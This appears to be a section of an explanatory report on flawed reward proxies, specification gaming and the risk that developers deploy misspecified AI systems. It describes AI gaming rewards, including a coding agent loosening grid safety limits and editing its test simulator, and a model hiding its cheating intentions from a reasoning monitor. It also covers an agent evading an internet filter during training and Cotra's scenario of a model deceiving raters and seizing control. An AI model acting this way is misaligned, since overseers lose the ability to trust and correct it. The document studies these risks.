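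Some published gains owe less to the checker than they appear to. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised one Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The problems may have been in the model's earlier training data, or the training may have brought out abilities it already had. Other model families improved little or got worse with random rewards, so checkers clearly contribute something, but a higher score on an old benchmark is poor evidence of how much they contribute.

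Language models that act as judges are the obvious alternative at this scale, but they tend to accept answers they should reject. In one experiment, 94% of the answers from a model trained against such a judge ended up being just one stock phrase, because the judge accepted it. So a developer may reasonably prefer test suites for code, even knowing all their weaknesses.

### Whether the fixes have kept pace

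Many individual fixes work. Gupta and Joshi report that tightening the checks on one set of agent tasks cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. Renaming the trains removed the incentive to list them. Developers can also look for faults in a checker before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes feeding the checker many varied inputs to see which wrong ones it accepts. Zhang used 16 sample answers per task from an untrained model to predict fairly well (correlation 0.80) which tests would later reward wrong programs.

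Which of a checker's errors a developer fixes may matter a great deal. In the multiplication experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Counting the checker's errors, the obvious measure of progress, would not reveal this difference. Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to start with wrong answers that the model already gives on many different problems.

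Fixes tend to be narrow, and new faults appear. Researchers retrained one language-model judge to reject the meaningless answers it had been accepting, which prevented all eight training collapses they had seen. A new search then found other meaningless answers that the improved judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Only seven studies in Gupta and Joshi's review tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. No defence has yet handled random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

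In the arithmetic task with the special word, researchers had to use a perfect checker at every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept writing the word.

Better AI models may help developers find and fix flawed tests. OpenAI says that flaws in benchmarks are easier to detect than they were recently, because models can now inspect the tests and the attempted solutions in detail. In one audit, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 vulnerable coding tasks for $3.60. But language models do not yet write tests reliably. In the same audit, 61.9% of the tests they wrote as repairs rejected the correct solution, so someone still has to check the new tests.

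## Whether developers would still use flawed proxies if the harm could be severe

Most of the flawed proxies in the earlier cases did limited damage, and somebody could usually correct them afterwards. A programmer can add a missing test in minutes, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days. Some researchers fear that developers will make the same kind of choice with systems powerful enough to cause a disaster. Their argument has five steps:

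1. A measurable proxy is cheaper to optimise than the target.
2. Competition rewards developers who use it.
3. Stronger optimisation widens the gap between the proxy and the target.
4. The resulting failures may stay hidden until nobody can reverse them.
5. Developers may therefore deploy a dangerously misspecified system even though they know about the risk.

Much of this comes from *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, with similar goals that are not, such as preventing crime. Trial and error works well for reducing reports, and machine learning can try far more strategies than people can. A police force that used machine learning to reduce complaints might hide its failures and pressure people who complain. Christiano expects people to notice such problems and improve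 the measures at first, but he thinks the system will eventually become too complex for them to correct. He also expects that countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes how a failure could stay hidden. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, gives reasons people might deploy a system they know is dangerous.

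### Why knowledge of the risk might not stop a developer

In one of AI Impacts' examples, a person has to decide whether to deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. She thinks there is a 1% chance that this model threatens humanity's survival. She cares a great deal about the future of humanity, but less than ten times as much as she cares about her career, and calling off the project would damage her career badly.

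A developer who values the future of humanity less than ten times as much as her career will consider a 1% risk to that future less bad than losing a tenth of her career. She will therefore deploy a model that poses this risk if calling it off would set her career back by more than a tenth. Competition makes her less careful still. If there is an 80% chance that a rival would deploy a similar model anyway, calling off her project removes only a fifth of the risk, so she will go ahead to avoid losing even a fiftieth of her career.

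By the same arithmetic, she has a good reason to stop when the risk is larger. With no rivals and a risk of 10%, the expected loss is nearly as large as her whole career. The argument is therefore most persuasive for risks that look small or that nobody can estimate well.

Unlike the developer in the earlier example, who left most of the harm to others, she would be one of the victims, but she would bear only a tiny share of the total harm. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. At that value, a 1% risk of death costs one person about $116,000, and the same risk to 8 billion people costs about $930 trillion.

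Customers face a similar choice. In another of AI Impacts' examples, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. He believes that giving business to such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity, but his own purchase adds very little to the problem, so he hires the AI lawyer and saves $9,900.

These examples show that a person with ordinary values could have an incentive to take the risk, but not how many people would take it. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* records a related objection that, although AI might help people invent a catastrophic technology, it is not clear that anyone would be likely to deploy it.

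### When leaving something out becomes disastrous

The claim that optimising a flawed proxy leads to disaster has some mathematical support. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete proxies, the system can slightly lower any omitted attribute that is above its minimum and use the freed resources to increase the proxy. So if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

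As in the √a + √b example, the harm is limited unless that minimum is very bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of unlimited harm has a second condition, that for any level of value u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact. Here this means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The condition tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or takes more resources.

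The recommender example shows how the loss develops. Overall value is the sum of four attributes (revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being), whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with high diversity and well-being, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
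| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The site ends up somewhat worse than it began. If diversity and well-being could keep falling below zero and free more resources as they fell, the loss would have no limit.

A designer who stopped the system at the second row would get the best possible result. In the first row, a small amount of extra resources adds seven times as much value when spent on revenue or engagement as when spent on diversity or well-being. In the second row, it adds the same value to all four, so shifting resources between them would gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular intervention can guarantee improvement if the designer keeps choosing a proxy made of whatever matters most at the time.

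This guarantee holds only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the designer's reactions, and doesn't interfere when the designer changes the proxy. If the system might waste resources without limit, the safest choice is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing. Another solution is a system that leaves alone every attribute the proxy omits, but then the designer has to protect things she failed to list.

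Businesses handle incomplete contracts in a similar way. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that a complete contract is usually impossible or too expensive to write, so the parties may sign an incomplete one and plan to renegotiate when they know more. The theorem on unlimited harm describes a developer who never revises the proxy.

### A theorem about very capable systems

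In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually fix them. They study what happens when an extremely capable system pursues a fixed consequentialist objective, meaning one that scores only outcomes. A reward for curing cancer by any method is consequentialist, but a reward for imitating human doctors is not, because it scores actions.

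One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward is higher when fewer outages occur and when the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so the software still passes. Both changes raise the reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

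Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network has no information about the world or about what people want, and it will probably fall over. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective knows the world very well, and it may rearrange everything to achieve something nobody wants. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold between these two outcomes, so it is worse than what the untrained robot achieves.

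The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let q be the share of outcomes that are safe, p the chance that the system can bring about any given outcome, and v the required probability of a safe result. The minimum number of bits is

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

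The part in square brackets measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes are attainable. She would have to supply a long list of safe outcomes, and the system would have to check 1/p outcomes on average to find one it could bring about.

The table uses v = 0.5. A person's choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the last column shows the minimum cost of the information at $1 per choice.

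| Share of outcomes that are safe | Chance that a given outcome is attainable | Minimum information | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits | $4,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits | $4 billion |
| So few that picking one out takes a terabyte | 1 in a billion | 4 × 10²¹ bits | More than all the money in the world |

Marklund and colleagues have something like the last row in mind. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula depends on the information needed to pick out any safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one. A large company could perhaps afford the feedback if safe outcomes are fairly common, but not if nearly every conceivable outcome is worthless noise. The theorem doesn't establish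 which case is closer to the truth.

Under these conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence. This is partly true by definition, because the threshold for catastrophe is never higher than the best result that uninformed behaviour can achieve, but it also describes many systems reasonably well. An agent that typed random characters would struggle to get any change to the grid's software accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

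A second result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, is more encouraging. It applies when the system optimises the proxy only gently and its behaviour stays close to uninformed behaviour. However little is known about what the designer wants, some proxy optimised at some strength will then do better than uninformed behaviour, unless the uninformed options are all equally good. The proof shows that a suitable strength exists but gives developers no practical way to find it.

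### Assumptions that real training may not meet

In the abstract of the catastrophe paper, Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial methods produce, but they qualify this in the conclusion. Developers usually stop training a language model early and then deploy it with its parameters frozen, so the deployed model is not explicitly maximising anything. It might behave as if it were, but they leave that question to future research. They also leave open how much developers can gain by continually updating the objective.

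The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. In practice, a system that learns that people dislike a blackout in one city can infer that they would dislike one in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, with perfect generalisation within each group and none between groups. They argue that the amount of information needed could still be enormous, because a group may be no easier to bring about than a single outcome. Real reward models fall between these extremes because they generalise imperfectly from one kind of case to another.

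Maier and colleagues reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion for a different reason. They argue that training for greater autonomy favours behaviour that is useful for almost any goal, such as staying in operation, gaining capabilities and avoiding human control. They acknowledge that some researchers dispute whether this tendency, known as instrumental convergence, is inevitable.

Experiments give mixed support to the claim that stronger optimisation widens the gap. In the software study, training on weak tests barely affected the quality of the model's programs, but accuracy on the arithmetic task with the special word collapsed almost completely. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* expresses doubt that the first half of Christiano's scenario is likely enough to worry about, and argues that it requires machine learning to favour easily measured goals much more strongly than people and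 their institutions already do.

### Failures that ordinary fixes may hide

If developers can see a failure and correct it, the theorems about fixed objectives matter much less. Cotra describes how correction could stop working. In her story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, rewarding it based on human ratings and other measures of performance. The raters make systematic mistakes, so a deceptive answer sometimes earns more reward than an honest one. Once Alex understands how its training works, it can earn the most reward by always looking safe and deceiving people when doing so increases its reward.

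Magma later deploys many copies of Alex to do scientific research, and people gradually lose track of what the copies are doing. Alex may then get more reward by seizing control of it than by continuing to please its raters. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Alex may learn to wait for a better opportunity.

Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to produce such models, and companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She adopts the assumptions about racing and precautions to make the discussion clearer, not because she believes them. But she doubts that all developers will stop when their models become dangerous, because she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to keep going and everyone else to feel pressure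 to build more powerful models first.

In her account, a company can work hard on safety and still miss the largest risk. Training of this kind may be enough to stop a model from making prejudiced remarks or deleting a customer's code, which companies have to do to sell their products. The Anthropic experiment on cheating found a mild version of this problem, since standard safety training corrected the model's behaviour only in chats.

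*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes how developers usually provoke false or harmful answers and penalise the model for them. One commenter replied that hard-coded limits on a model's output would more easily prevent most of the failures imagined in the post. Such a limit could probably stop a program from deleting files, but it would be much harder to write one that recognises faked data in a research report, which is one of those failures.

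Christiano adds that if developers correct every minor problem quickly, there may never be a medium-sized accident to persuade them that expensive precautions against a large one are worthwhile. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a long run of successful corrections would look the same whether or not the danger existed.

Even an undetected failure does not lead directly to human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the first failure, its spread, the failure to stop it and the failure to recover each need separate evidence. The energy grid story, for example, explains how a blackout could start, but not why engineers could not restore power. A developer could still cause very severe harm that falls far short of extinction.

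### Whether past choices predict future ones

How developers treat small failures may be a poor guide to how they would treat large ones. A misleading translation score does almost no harm, and most of the cars with flawed reward functions drove only in simulators. More severe harm would likely bring more lawsuits, more damage to the company's reputation and more attention from regulators. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm would accept $1 million of harm to save $200,000, as in the earlier example, but not $10 million of harm for the same saving.

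Liability deters a company less when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion can earn $1 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million, and the release looks profitable. A rule that requires approval before release avoids this problem, though it relies on the regulator to recognise a dangerous model.

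Competitive pressure also grows as the product becomes more valuable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying that the race would happen without him. It argues that developers who worry about catastrophe face a collective action problem, which only coordination among all the relevant companies and governments could solve. This is the same collective trap that developers face over translation scores, but with much higher stakes.

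### What researchers and company leaders say

Many AI researchers take the risk of misspecified objectives seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 41% called this a very important problem, and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field. More than half thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now.

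In a 2023 survey cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In an older survey quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less.

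People outside the field have similar worries. Most of the national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

None of this is evidence of how developers will behave. Most people who write AI papers don't decide when a company releases a model, and those who do can release it despite their worries. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, and his company continues to build advanced models. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes a warning from Anthropic that competitive races could lead companies or countries to deploy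 untrustworthy systems.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI's conduct somewhat supports the view that developers become more careful as the stakes rise. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, according to Axios. *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, another agent got past a filter on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and tool use with its most capable models.

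Later that month, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is better evidence of caution than the pauses, because OpenAI acted on a test result rather than after a real incident. In April 2025, by contrast, it had released the flattering version of ChatGPT despite its testers' doubts. But OpenAI could detect the failures that led to the pauses and the shelved release, so they don't show what it would do about a model that passed every test but left some experts uneasy.

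OpenAI also avoids one convenient proxy because of a known danger. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an automated grader could easily penalise any reasoning that mentions cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported that a model trained this way learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. The company's practice is to keep the reasoning from automated graders during training, so that people can still use it to detect misbehaviour. However, giving up this proxy is probably a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a release.

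Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 supports the other side. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company may do little good if a less careful rival takes its place. But AI Impacts expects the same reasoning from people who deploy dangerous systems, and if every leading company followed it in a close race, none would pause.

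Anthropic still paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks that summer, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but without a promise its rivals cannot count on a pause, so they have less reason to slow down themselves.
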